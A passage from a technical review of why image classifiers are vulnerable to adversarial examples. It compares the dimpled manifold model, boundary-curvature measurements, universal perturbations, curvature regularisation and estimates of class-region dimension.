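For a flat boundary, the two experiments measure the same angle, so they are not independent. On MNIST, both values are only about half the baseline, so adversarial changes follow the manifold more closely than random ones do. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. ImageNet is also below the baseline, and only CIFAR-10 is above it. Adversarial changes on both datasets are about 80° from the manifold, compared with 78° for random changes on CIFAR-10 and 81° on ImageNet.

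The √(n/m) rule assumes a nearly flat boundary, but researchers can also measure the baseline directly. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (2023) reports such an experiment on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with PGD restricted to a randomly chosen set of colour values. The same caution about baselines applies to the "gradient leaking" hypothesis of Li, Cheng and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that gradients point roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

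Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of the change in the scores came from the on-manifold part alone. It was 8% on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, and they concluded that the networks' classifications change mainly because of the off-manifold part. But if the scores are nearly linear and the change to the image follows the gradient, this share is 1/R². A random subspace would give about 2%, 4% and 2% respectively, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results are what we should expect from counting dimensions.

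A network that responded only to the directions in which photographs vary would have an R of 1. The standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are instead about as steep in a typical off-manifold direction as in a typical on-manifold one. This supports every theory in which off-manifold directions cause the vulnerability, but not the claim that the slope is especially steep in those directions.

The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. They computed the subspace at the autoencoder's rebuilt version of each photograph but used it for the original. The average distance between the two images was 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the adversarial changes had average lengths of only about 0.30 and 0.15. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller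 distances, about 0.55 and 3.9, but these are still larger than the adversarial changes.

#### What the images show

In pictures of the two parts, the on-manifold part of an attack that turns an MNIST "8" into a "2" darkens the strokes that close the two loops. When an attack turns a CIFAR-10 plane into a ship, the on-manifold part colours the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold part is hard to interpret, but it is almost enough on its own to change the network's prediction, while the on-manifold part barely affects the scores.

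Attacks confined to the manifold produce changes that are easier to interpret. One adds a circle at the top of a "7" to make a "9", and another recolours a plane and shortens its wings to make a bird. On ImageNet the changes are too faint to see, but amplifying them shows a small object in a shark's jaws turning orange, like a goldfish. The networks evidently respond to some meaningful features as well as to noise.

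The method may account for part of this effect. Every on-manifold change combines alterations that the decoder can make, so even a random change might look smooth and object-like after projection. Shamir and colleagues could check this by projecting random changes onto the same subspace and showing the results alongside.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues described their work on initial weights that remain after training as a continuation of the dimpled manifold paper. Their theorem about small perpendicular changes also shows on which side of the data the boundary lies. The data lie in a linear subspace, with ℓ of the d input dimensions perpendicular to it. Each of the m hidden units adds to the score of one class or the other with a fixed weight of 1/√m.

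The proof builds an adversarial direction out of these leftover weights. For an image of the positive class, it adds up the perpendicular weights of all the units that favour the negative class and subtracts those of the units that favour the positive class. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the units interfere very little. Moving along this direction therefore raises the inputs of the first group of units and does not raise those of the second. With high probability, the answer flips after a change no longer than

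8√2 · N · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ),

where N is the size of the network's output for the image and k is now the number of active units that favour the opposite class. The same direction works for every image in the subspace, with its sign reversed for the other class. So the two classes have the boundary on opposite sides, as in the dimpled manifold model.

The limit is too loose to be of much use for actual photographs. If k is a quarter of m and 97% of the dimensions are perpendicular, the limit is about 46 times the output. For a CIFAR-10 image with an output of 1, that is most of the cube's diagonal of 55. The theorem is more informative about how the necessary change scales with d. Training practically stops once the smallest output for a training image reaches about log² d, while an image's length grows with √d. For the images with the smallest outputs, the necessary change therefore becomes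 a vanishing fraction of the image's length as d grows.

The theorem also explains the boundary's closeness differently. In the dimpled manifold model, training pulls the boundary in and makes the scores steep, whereas in the theorem the scores are steep from the start and training fails to flatten them. Melamed and colleagues' own drawings fit the theorem's explanation better. They trained networks on 7 points along a line in two dimensions and on 25 points in a plane in three. With default settings, a short perpendicular step crossed the boundary. With smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights, the boundary was much farther away in that direction, and in one set of drawings it was almost perpendicular to the data. These networks also classified all the points correctly, so a network can learn such data without keeping its boundary close to them.

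They found the same pattern in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance needed for unrestricted and off-manifold attacks, but had almost no effect on the distance needed for attacks within the subspace. Whether a similar theorem holds for curved manifolds is an open problem.

### Objections and a rival explanation

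Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, published a video about the model in June 2021. The video's catalogue page on Let's Play Index, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, includes his description. In it, he says he disagrees with the paper, lists a "Stretchy Feature Model" in his outline and links to replication code. He does not give his reasons for disagreeing, so the description adds little to the objections above.

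Haldar and colleagues instead argue that the boundary is close to the data because training stops too early. In their example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs to check for a beak. Wing length varies much more than the presence of a beak. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the feature that varies more, so it learns the other slowly. In the simple networks they analyse, a feature with a tenth of the spread takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn. Adversarial training would help by increasing the spread in directions where the data vary little.

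Haldar and colleagues tested the prediction that very long training on unaltered images moves the decision boundary away from those images. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under PGD kept rising. After up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 reached about 60%. That is well above the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and would be extraordinary for a network that never trained on an adversarial image. Gradient masking is a serious concern, because scores that keep growing flatten the loss, and Haldar and colleagues attacked the networks only with PGD.

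If the improvement is real, the boundary is close to the manifold for only part of training. The distances measured for the ResNet-50 levelled off, but that would not contradict this, because ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the network's internal signals, and Haldar and colleagues saw no improvement in networks with such layers.

### Transfer between networks

Shamir and colleagues say the main open problem for their model is transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different designs, starting weights and training images. They cannot yet explain it, but they hope the shared shape of the image manifold will help. They also expect training to reach the same boundary from any starting point, because the boundary can pass above one group of images and below another without conflict.

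However, networks can share a manifold without sharing a boundary. Even with one spare dimension, a boundary that passes below the first class and above the second has a mirror image that fits the data equally well, and thousands of spare dimensions allow far more such alternatives. The problem is worse under the theorem, where the adversarial direction comes entirely from random starting weights. In 3,000 dimensions, two such directions are so nearly perpendicular that a step along one typically moves only about 2% as far along the other. An adversarial change for one network would then almost never fool a second.

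But adversarial digits transferred between Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks. For that much transfer to occur, something in the data must give different networks similar off-manifold directions. The small offsets between clusters that Haldar and colleagues described in earlier work could do this, because every network trained on the same kind of images would learn them.

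## Boundary shape in many directions at once

The dimpled manifold drawings have only one dimension outside the image manifold. Many popular explanations of adversarial examples show image space in two dimensions, with a boundary so wrinkled that it passes close to every image. To test such pictures, researchers have measured how the boundary bends and how far it is from a single image in many directions.

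### The wrinkled boundary

In a blog post, *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, Gabriel Wu describes four scenarios for a classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly:

1. No small change fools it.
2. Most images have a small change that fools it, but each needs its own.
3. A single small change fools it on most images.
4. Every small change fools it.

Wu draws the second scenario with wrinkled, almost fractal boundaries. A wrinkled boundary is long compared with the area it encloses, so most points inside are close to it. Wu warns that the drawings are only rough aids to intuition, and in high dimensions most points can be near the boundary without any wrinkles, since even a smooth ball has almost all its volume near its surface.

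If the boundary were wrinkled, a straight line between two photographs of the same class should leave the class and re-enter it many times. The distance from an image to the boundary should jump between neighbouring directions, and the boundary should bend sharply, towards the image in some places and away from it in others.

### Measuring how a boundary bends

A plane that contains the perpendicular to the boundary at a point and one direction v along the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve. The size of the curve's curvature at that point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Papers differ on the sign. Here, curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, like a bowl with the image inside, and negative where it bends away, like a ball seen from outside.

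Let F be the score of the correct class minus that of a rival, and let H be the matrix of F's second derivatives. If v has length one, the curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The first principal curvature at a point is the greatest value of κ there, and each later one is the greatest value among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. They are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator, which is computed from second derivatives. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore use networks with smooth units or compare gradients a short distance apart.

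With positive curvature, short steps in more directions can reach the boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d and the boundary follows a circle of radius R that encloses the image. A step at right angles to the shortest path then reaches the boundary at a distance of √(2Rd − d²). With d = 0.2 and R = 2, this distance is 0.87, whereas a step of any length in that direction would miss a flat boundary. R cannot be smaller than d, because another part of the boundary would then be closer to the image than the supposed nearest point.

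### Connected regions and a few curved directions

Wu suggests that each class's region is probably broken into many separate pieces. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found no sign of this in CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. They searched for a path between two images with the same label, starting with the straight line. If the line left the class, they moved its midpoint by the smallest change that restored the label, then repeated the procedure on each half.

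They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind: two photographs, a photograph and an adversarial image with the same label, and a photograph and random static altered to receive that label. In every case, they found a path between the two images that kept the same label at all the sampled points. The adversarial pairs matter most for the pockets hypothesis, because they suggest that a picture altered to be labelled "puma" lies in the same region as real pumas. The region could still have long, thin arms, and checking only sampled points can miss a narrow gap in the path.

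The straight line between two photographs stayed in the class for about 80% of pairs. Mixtures of five or more photographs usually did not, so the regions, though connected, are not convex. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 89% of the lines between correctly classified test images of ships stay in the "ship" region, and that chains of such lines join every pair. It also calls the region star-shaped, but these counts do not establish that, because a star-shaped region must contain a single point whose straight lines to all other points stay inside the region. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines a property stronger than connectedness, that any loop inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

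Fawzi and colleagues then measured curvature at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and only a few were large. The strongly curved directions were similar from image to image. They derived 200 shared directions from 100 training images, and the boundary near new images was much more curved along the leading ones than along random directions.

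They also measured how much of various changes lay within these 200 directions, as a fraction of the change's length:

| Change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From one photograph to another | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random changes matches the expected value for 200 of 3,072 dimensions, √(200/3,072) = 0.255. Compared with random changes, adversarial changes lie far more in the curved directions, and differences between photographs far less. This limits what we can learn from straight lines between photographs, because they run mostly outside the directions in which the boundary bends.

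*Classification regions of deep neural networks* says in its text that the boundary's average curvature near natural images was negative, but a table in the same paper labels it positive. Whichever is correct, the sign was the same for 97% of original images with LeNet and 94% with NiN, and the opposite for 96% and 93% of adversarial images, respectively. The sign reverses because a minimal adversarial change moves the image just across the boundary, so the curvature of the same surface is measured from the other side.

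Fawzi and colleagues used this to detect adversarial images on ImageNet, with more than 95% accuracy for GoogLeNet. Accuracy fell when they made the adversarial changes two or five times larger, so an attacker could weaken detection by moving farther past the boundary.

### Universal perturbations

Of Wu's scenarios, researchers have observed the third, which Wu draws as a set of boundaries that all face roughly the same way. The 2017 paper *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which Wu summarises, found single patterns that fool a network on a large share of photographs while changing each colour value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. Some of these patterns also worked on several networks.

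Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, found that this explanation is incomplete. They compared two models of the boundary, with every image at distance 1 from it. In the first, the boundary is flat near each image, and the shortest paths to it from all the images lie in a subspace of m dimensions. There is then a single perturbation, of length about √m, that fools the network on most images when added or subtracted. But in deep networks m is usually larger than the number of classes, so this perturbation is too long to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

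In the second model, the boundary near most images has a curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared subspace of m dimensions. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of about

1/√κ + 1/(κ√m).

The more sharply the boundary bends towards the images, the shorter the perturbation. The proof also predicts that random vectors from the shared subspace will fool the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet. They found the subspace from 100 CIFAR-10 training images, drew random vectors from it and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary noise fools the network on most images. These vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original search method, which needs at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of shortest paths did worse.

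This is strong evidence for shared curved directions, because the prediction came from the geometry and the test used new images. Such directions also explain why retraining on a few universal perturbations helped little. The subspace contains many others, and those sampled from it were nearly perpendicular to one another. The subspaces of LeNet and NiN also overlapped, which could explain some of the transfer between networks that the dimpled manifold model does not.

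Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested what such directions do for the classifier by finding the most curved ones for each class and moving images along them. Adding a faint diamond pattern changed NiN's prediction from "deer" to "frog", and the same pattern produced "frog" from almost any starting image. Steps along the most negatively curved directions instead pushed images out of a class, and steps along flat directions changed little.

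Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks classify images using the same directions that make them vulnerable, so suppressing those directions must reduce accuracy. The table above shows that photographs differ very little along the shared curved directions, but a network can still rely on a small difference if its scores change steeply enough there, as in boundary tilting. The loss of accuracy applies to a network that already depends on these directions, and another network might learn to use different ones.

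### Counting perpendicular adversarial directions

Another way to test for pockets is to count how many perpendicular directions lead to nearby errors. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues did this in 2017 with sets of perpendicular directions that all point partly along an attack. A high count doesn't require a curved boundary. If the boundary is flat and at distance d, m perpendicular directions can each have a component of 1/√m along the shortest path to it, and each then reaches the boundary after a distance of d√m. An attacker who can move five times the shortest distance therefore has 25 perpendicular adversarial directions.

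Paiton and colleagues found a flaw in the method used by Tramèr and colleagues, which clipped colour values to the permitted range after choosing the directions. Clipping changes the angles between the directions. For a black image with two pixels, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (1, 0), which is only 45° from the first. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found that no pair of directions was exactly perpendicular after clipping. Clipped directions can still be independent, so the flaw makes the earlier count unreliable but does not show that the true number is small.

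### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues kept the changes perpendicular to each other and within the valid range during the search. For each image, they looked for the shortest change that causes any error, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on, stopping at 50 directions. They tested standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all four networks classified correctly. They found all 50 directions for every image.

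Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at several distances along the first ten directions. The numbers below, converted from their figures for the two ResNet-50 networks, show for how many of 100 images the search found the boundary within each distance.

| l2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th | Robust, 1st | Robust, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
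| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

If a ten-class network were linear around an image, the gaps between the correct class's score and the scores of the other nine classes could change along only nine independent directions, so this search would never find a tenth. In the standard network, the search found a tenth direction within 0.25 for 89 images. The network is therefore not linear over that distance, and its boundary lies close to the image in more directions than nine flat surfaces could.

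#### Between the directions

A boundary could be close along all 50 directions and far away between them. To check for this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of the first few directions, then of progressively more, and used a binary search to find the boundary along each combination. The distances grew smoothly with the number of directions, and most of the growth came from the first few. The results were similar for both designs.

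They also computed a distance coefficient for each subspace by dividing the largest distance to the boundary found between the chosen directions by the largest distance along them. The robust network had lower coefficients than the standard one, so its boundary distance varied less with direction.

The published cross-sections are ordered by this coefficient. Each plane contains one of the chosen directions and the farthest boundary point in the random sample, so the planes were chosen to show the boundary where it is least even. In some planes the distance to the boundary changes smoothly, but in a smaller number the boundary reaches much farther out between the directions.

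#### Curvature

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained versions of the networks with smooth units. They took measurements for 50 of the images, at boundary points along the first ten directions. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and the curvatures were more extreme in the adversarial subspace than in random ones. The boundary was more curved between an image and an adversarial example than between two test images. The robust network's boundary was flatter in both places, and the difference was larger near adversarial examples.

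The average curvature near images was negative for standard networks, as in the text of Fawzi and colleagues. This can be true even when a boundary is nearby in 50 perpendicular directions. A perpendicular step cannot reach a surface that bends away from the image everywhere, but the average can be negative even if a few directions have strong positive curvature, and perpendicular steps can also reach boundaries with other classes. For eight of the ten classes, the errors around an image were spread more evenly over the wrong classes in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one. With WideResNet-70, this was true of only six.

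Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. The error they report for the formula of Poole and colleagues (2016) is exactly what one extra curvature of zero would produce, which is negligible in 3,072 dimensions. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis did much worse because it did not scale the gradient to length one. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* also prints the formula without this scaling. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements may still be correct, depending on what the researchers actually computed.

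### Do the measurements refute pockets and spikes?

Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict two explanations of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues attributed them to isolated pockets, and a 2019 paper by Tao Yu and colleagues attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary. A lone pocket or protrusion would bring the boundary close in one direction but leave it far in most others.

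The 50 directions alone do not rule out pockets, because a search could find a different pocket in each direction if pockets were as dense as Szegedy and colleagues suggested. The random samples between the directions are better evidence, but they have several weaknesses.

Paiton and colleagues dropped every sample whose boundary point had colour values outside the permitted range. They kept at least 40% of the samples for the standard network and 60% for the robust one, so they may have dropped more than half in some of the standard network's subspaces. Dropping these samples is reasonable for finding valid adversarial images, but it distorts the measured shape of the boundary. Distant points are more likely to fall outside the range, so the remaining distances are too short on average, and the distance coefficients may be too low. The problem was worse on MNIST, where about 90% of the standard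 network's samples were out of range with only six directions.

The binary search is also poorly suited to finding wrinkles. It starts with a correctly classified point and a misclassified one and narrows the gap until it reaches a crossing, which need not be the first. It could miss a thin sliver of another class closer to the image. The distances along the 50 directions are also upper bounds. A better search could shorten these distances but not lengthen them, and it might reveal finer structure.

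Smooth growth in distance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the distance to a flat boundary also grows smoothly, roughly with the square root of the number of directions. The 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 in image space. They are also unrepresentative of the rest, because the search selected directions in which the boundary was close.

Isolated pockets of misclassified images now look very unlikely as a general explanation for adversarial examples. Paths connect adversarial images to real photographs of the class the network assigns, the error rates that Ford and colleagues measured under noise fit a nearly flat boundary, and the boundary is close to images in many combinations of directions. A boundary wrinkled throughout image space looks equally unlikely, because many of the principal curvatures are near zero.

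The case against protrusions is weaker. A blunt bulge of another class towards the image would produce negative curvature, and some cross-sections show the boundary much farther away between the chosen directions. The results count against needle-like spikes but do not rule out broad bulges.

### Does flattening the boundary make a network robust?

Robust networks have flatter boundaries, but the flatness could be a by-product of adversarial training. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples.

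They worked with the curvature of the loss, and derived limits on the boundary distance by treating the loss as quadratic around an image. Let c be the rise in loss needed to cause an error, g the gradient, and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The boundary distance is then at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c and ‖g‖ both equal to 1, the formula gives 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12. The value approaches 1 as ν approaches zero. If the gradient points exactly in the most curved direction, the formula gives the distance itself.

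Curvature regularisation (CURE) compares the gradient at each training image with the gradient a short step away in an adversarial direction, and penalises the squared difference. Already trained CIFAR-10 networks were trained further with CURE for 20 passes through the data, then attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
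|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The gain is mostly real. An attack that uses no gradients was less successful than PGD, a good sign that CURE does not simply mask gradients. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used stronger attacks, which lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 38.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces, not a by-product.

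However, the loss and the boundary can curve differently. A linear classifier has a flat boundary but a curved loss, and rescaling its scores changes the curvature of the loss without changing the boundary. CURE can also make the loss less steep, which might explain the gain, rather than lower curvature. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimates the curvature of the boundary itself and reports a link with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But comparing trained networks cannot separate the effects of curvature and steepness.

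In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) separated the curvature of the loss from the size of its gradient by dividing the first by the second. This normalised curvature stays the same if the loss is multiplied by a constant. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and penalised normalised curvature, gradient size or both.

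| Training | Gradient size | Normalised curvature | Accuracy, l2 attack of 0.1 | Accuracy, l2 attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

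Reducing normalised curvature by almost three quarters barely improved robustness. CURE and the gradient penalty gave the same gradient size and nearly the same robustness, although CURE left the curvature higher. Most of CURE's benefit therefore probably comes from making the loss less steep. The gradient penalty also lowered curvature, so its effect is not limited to steepness.

Low curvature does help once the gradient is small. Adding the curvature penalty to the gradient penalty raised accuracy under PGD attacks by 2.3 percentage points at a distance of 0.1 and by 4.6 at 0.2. This fits the theory, because a gentle slope at the image protects it only as far as the slope stays gentle. These distances are quite small, and the relative importance of gradient and curvature could differ at larger ones. Srinivas and colleagues also worked with the loss, so their experiment does not show what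 flattening the boundary directly would do.

A gradient penalty can make a classifier nearly as robust as adversarial training does on much larger images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a vision transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained model, and it was slightly more accurate than that model on unaltered images.

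With the same penalty, a ResNet-50 with smooth units reached 30.0% accuracy under attack, but one with ReLUs reached only 6.8%. The ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered images fell sharply during this training, to 16.9%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the ReLU network's poor results to abrupt changes in its gradient, which make the penalty hard to minimise. Adversarial training gave almost the same robustness with either kind of unit.

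## The size of the region assigned to each class

Paiton and colleagues measured outwards from single photographs in 50 directions, whereas Salvatore and colleagues started with the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They propose that this set is so large that every image lies close to every class. A photograph of a dog would then be near the "cat" region, the "truck" region and all the others. This would explain why attackers can usually choose which wrong class the network assigns. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, doing so required only a few times the mean squared change needed to produce any wrong class.

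### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues call the set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For class c, it contains every image x in the cube with

p(c | x) > 0.9,

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. They sample it in four steps:

1. Start from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of p(c | x) and move the image a small step along it.
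3. Clip any colour values that have left the permitted range.
4. Repeat until p(c | x) exceeds 0.9, then keep the image.

They collected up to a million such images and estimated their dimension in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the images spread out substantially. The two-nearest-neighbour method divides each image's distance to its second-closest neighbour by its distance to the closest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m with probability m^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

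*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced this method and tested it on curved and unevenly sampled data up to dimension 20. The method underestimates much higher dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their large estimates as lower bounds.

### Dimensions of standard networks

The class regions of standard networks had far higher estimated dimensions than photographs of the same classes.

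| Network and image size | Participation ratio, region | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest neighbours, region | Nearest neighbours, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
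| CLIP, scenes such as a bedroom (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

The threshold for the ImageNet region was 0.8. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It scores how well an image matches a text, so its region contains the images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a given description. This threshold is strict, since a real photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against a vague description and white noise scores about 0.25.

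Salvatore and colleagues also gave CLIP the meaningless prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The region for this prompt had about the same dimension as the region for a bedroom, and samples from both looked like noise. The estimated dimension evidently does not depend on the concept.

They call the gap between 3,060 and 20 dimensions "exponential misalignment". Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they infer that there are exponentially many images that the network classifies as a cat but people do not.

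### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d directions, and each of them adds 1/6, the mean squared difference between two random colour values. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, so it has to cover only the part of that distance that lies beyond R.

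In their simulation, D is 3,072 and the radii are drawn evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3.

- For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or 509. The second is zero because √(20/6) is only 1.8. The total is 509, close to the simulated value of about 500.
- For d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6 = 2. The second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The total is 13, but the simulation gave about 50 near full dimension.

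The formula fails in the second case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A random image extends beyond the ellipsoid mainly along the short axes, and a single average radius doesn't reflect how short they are. Finding the closest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 53, so the simulation is right and the formula is too low.

Near full dimension, however, the distance depends on the radii and hardly on d, so a high-dimensional region is close only if it is also wide. For example, a ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions has a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, which is nearly as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

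Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii of the ellipsoid in the simulation to match their estimate of the volume of the standard network's region, but those radii give it a volume of about 10²⁷⁵, while the cube of all images has a volume of 1. A ball with a volume of 1 would have a radius of 13.4 and a squared distance of about 85.

The model's distances are also much too long to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that 98 out of 100 photographs were within 0.25 of a standard network's boundary.

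### Eighteen networks compared

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have regions of lower dimension, and that these regions are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%.

Both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 150, both many times higher than for photographs. The squared distance from random noise to the region was about 600 for the lowest dimensions and fell towards zero for the highest. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Salvatore and colleagues describe the correlations as clear but give no coefficients in the text.

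The decline in dimension is uneven across classes. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Its frog region was almost as spread out as the regions of a network with no robustness, so a network can become much more robust while the dimension of some regions hardly changes.

#### What the samples look like

Salvatore and colleagues published sample images for every class and network. All the samples from the standard network and the network with 43.21% robust accuracy look like noise. In the network with 60.04% robust accuracy, the dog and the horse are recognisable, and their regions have participation ratios of 307 and 289. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a horse, a dog and a deer are recognisable, and their regions have participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Most samples from the robust networks still look like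 noise, and the recognisable ones come from the regions with the lowest dimensions. These are visual impressions and were not tested by asking people to name the animals.

Two measurements support the impression that samples from robust networks are only somewhat closer to photographs than samples from standard networks. In natural images, power falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the spatial frequency, so coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones. Samples from standard networks have equal power at all frequencies, like white noise, and those from robust networks are in between. But the main directions in which the samples vary match those of photographs little better than chance, even for the most robust networks.

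### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

The word "dimension" is misleading for these regions. For robust and standard networks alike, each region has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary mathematical sense, because the network's probabilities vary continuously and so each region contains small solid balls. A participation ratio of 250 means that the samples spread out mainly in about 250 directions. The ratio does not measure volume, since shrinking a region by the same factor in every direction leaves it unchanged.

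The spread of the samples depends on where the search begins. For standard networks, the search barely moves the image, so the samples should be about as spread out as the noise they started from. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, provide a way to check this. They show that a finite sample biases the participation ratio downwards. When every colour value is known, their approximate rule becomes

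1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true,

where N is the number of samples. Pure noise in 3,072 dimensions has a true value of 3,072, so a million samples should give 3,063. The table compares such predictions with the published results. The nearest-neighbour predictions come from a rougher calculation of how the distances between a million noise images vary.

| Measurement | Published result | Expected for pure noise |
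|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| Participation ratio, ImageNet | over 130,000 | about 130,800 |
| Participation ratio, CLIP, large images | over 135,000 | about 130,800 |
| Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 | at least 500 | about 500 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP, large images | at least 3,450 | about 3,500 |

The figures agree very closely with those expected from noise images, except that CLIP's participation ratio is slightly higher than a million such images should give. The variances of the standard network's samples also cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or 0.083. The main figures for standard networks are therefore what the method would produce if the search had not moved the images.

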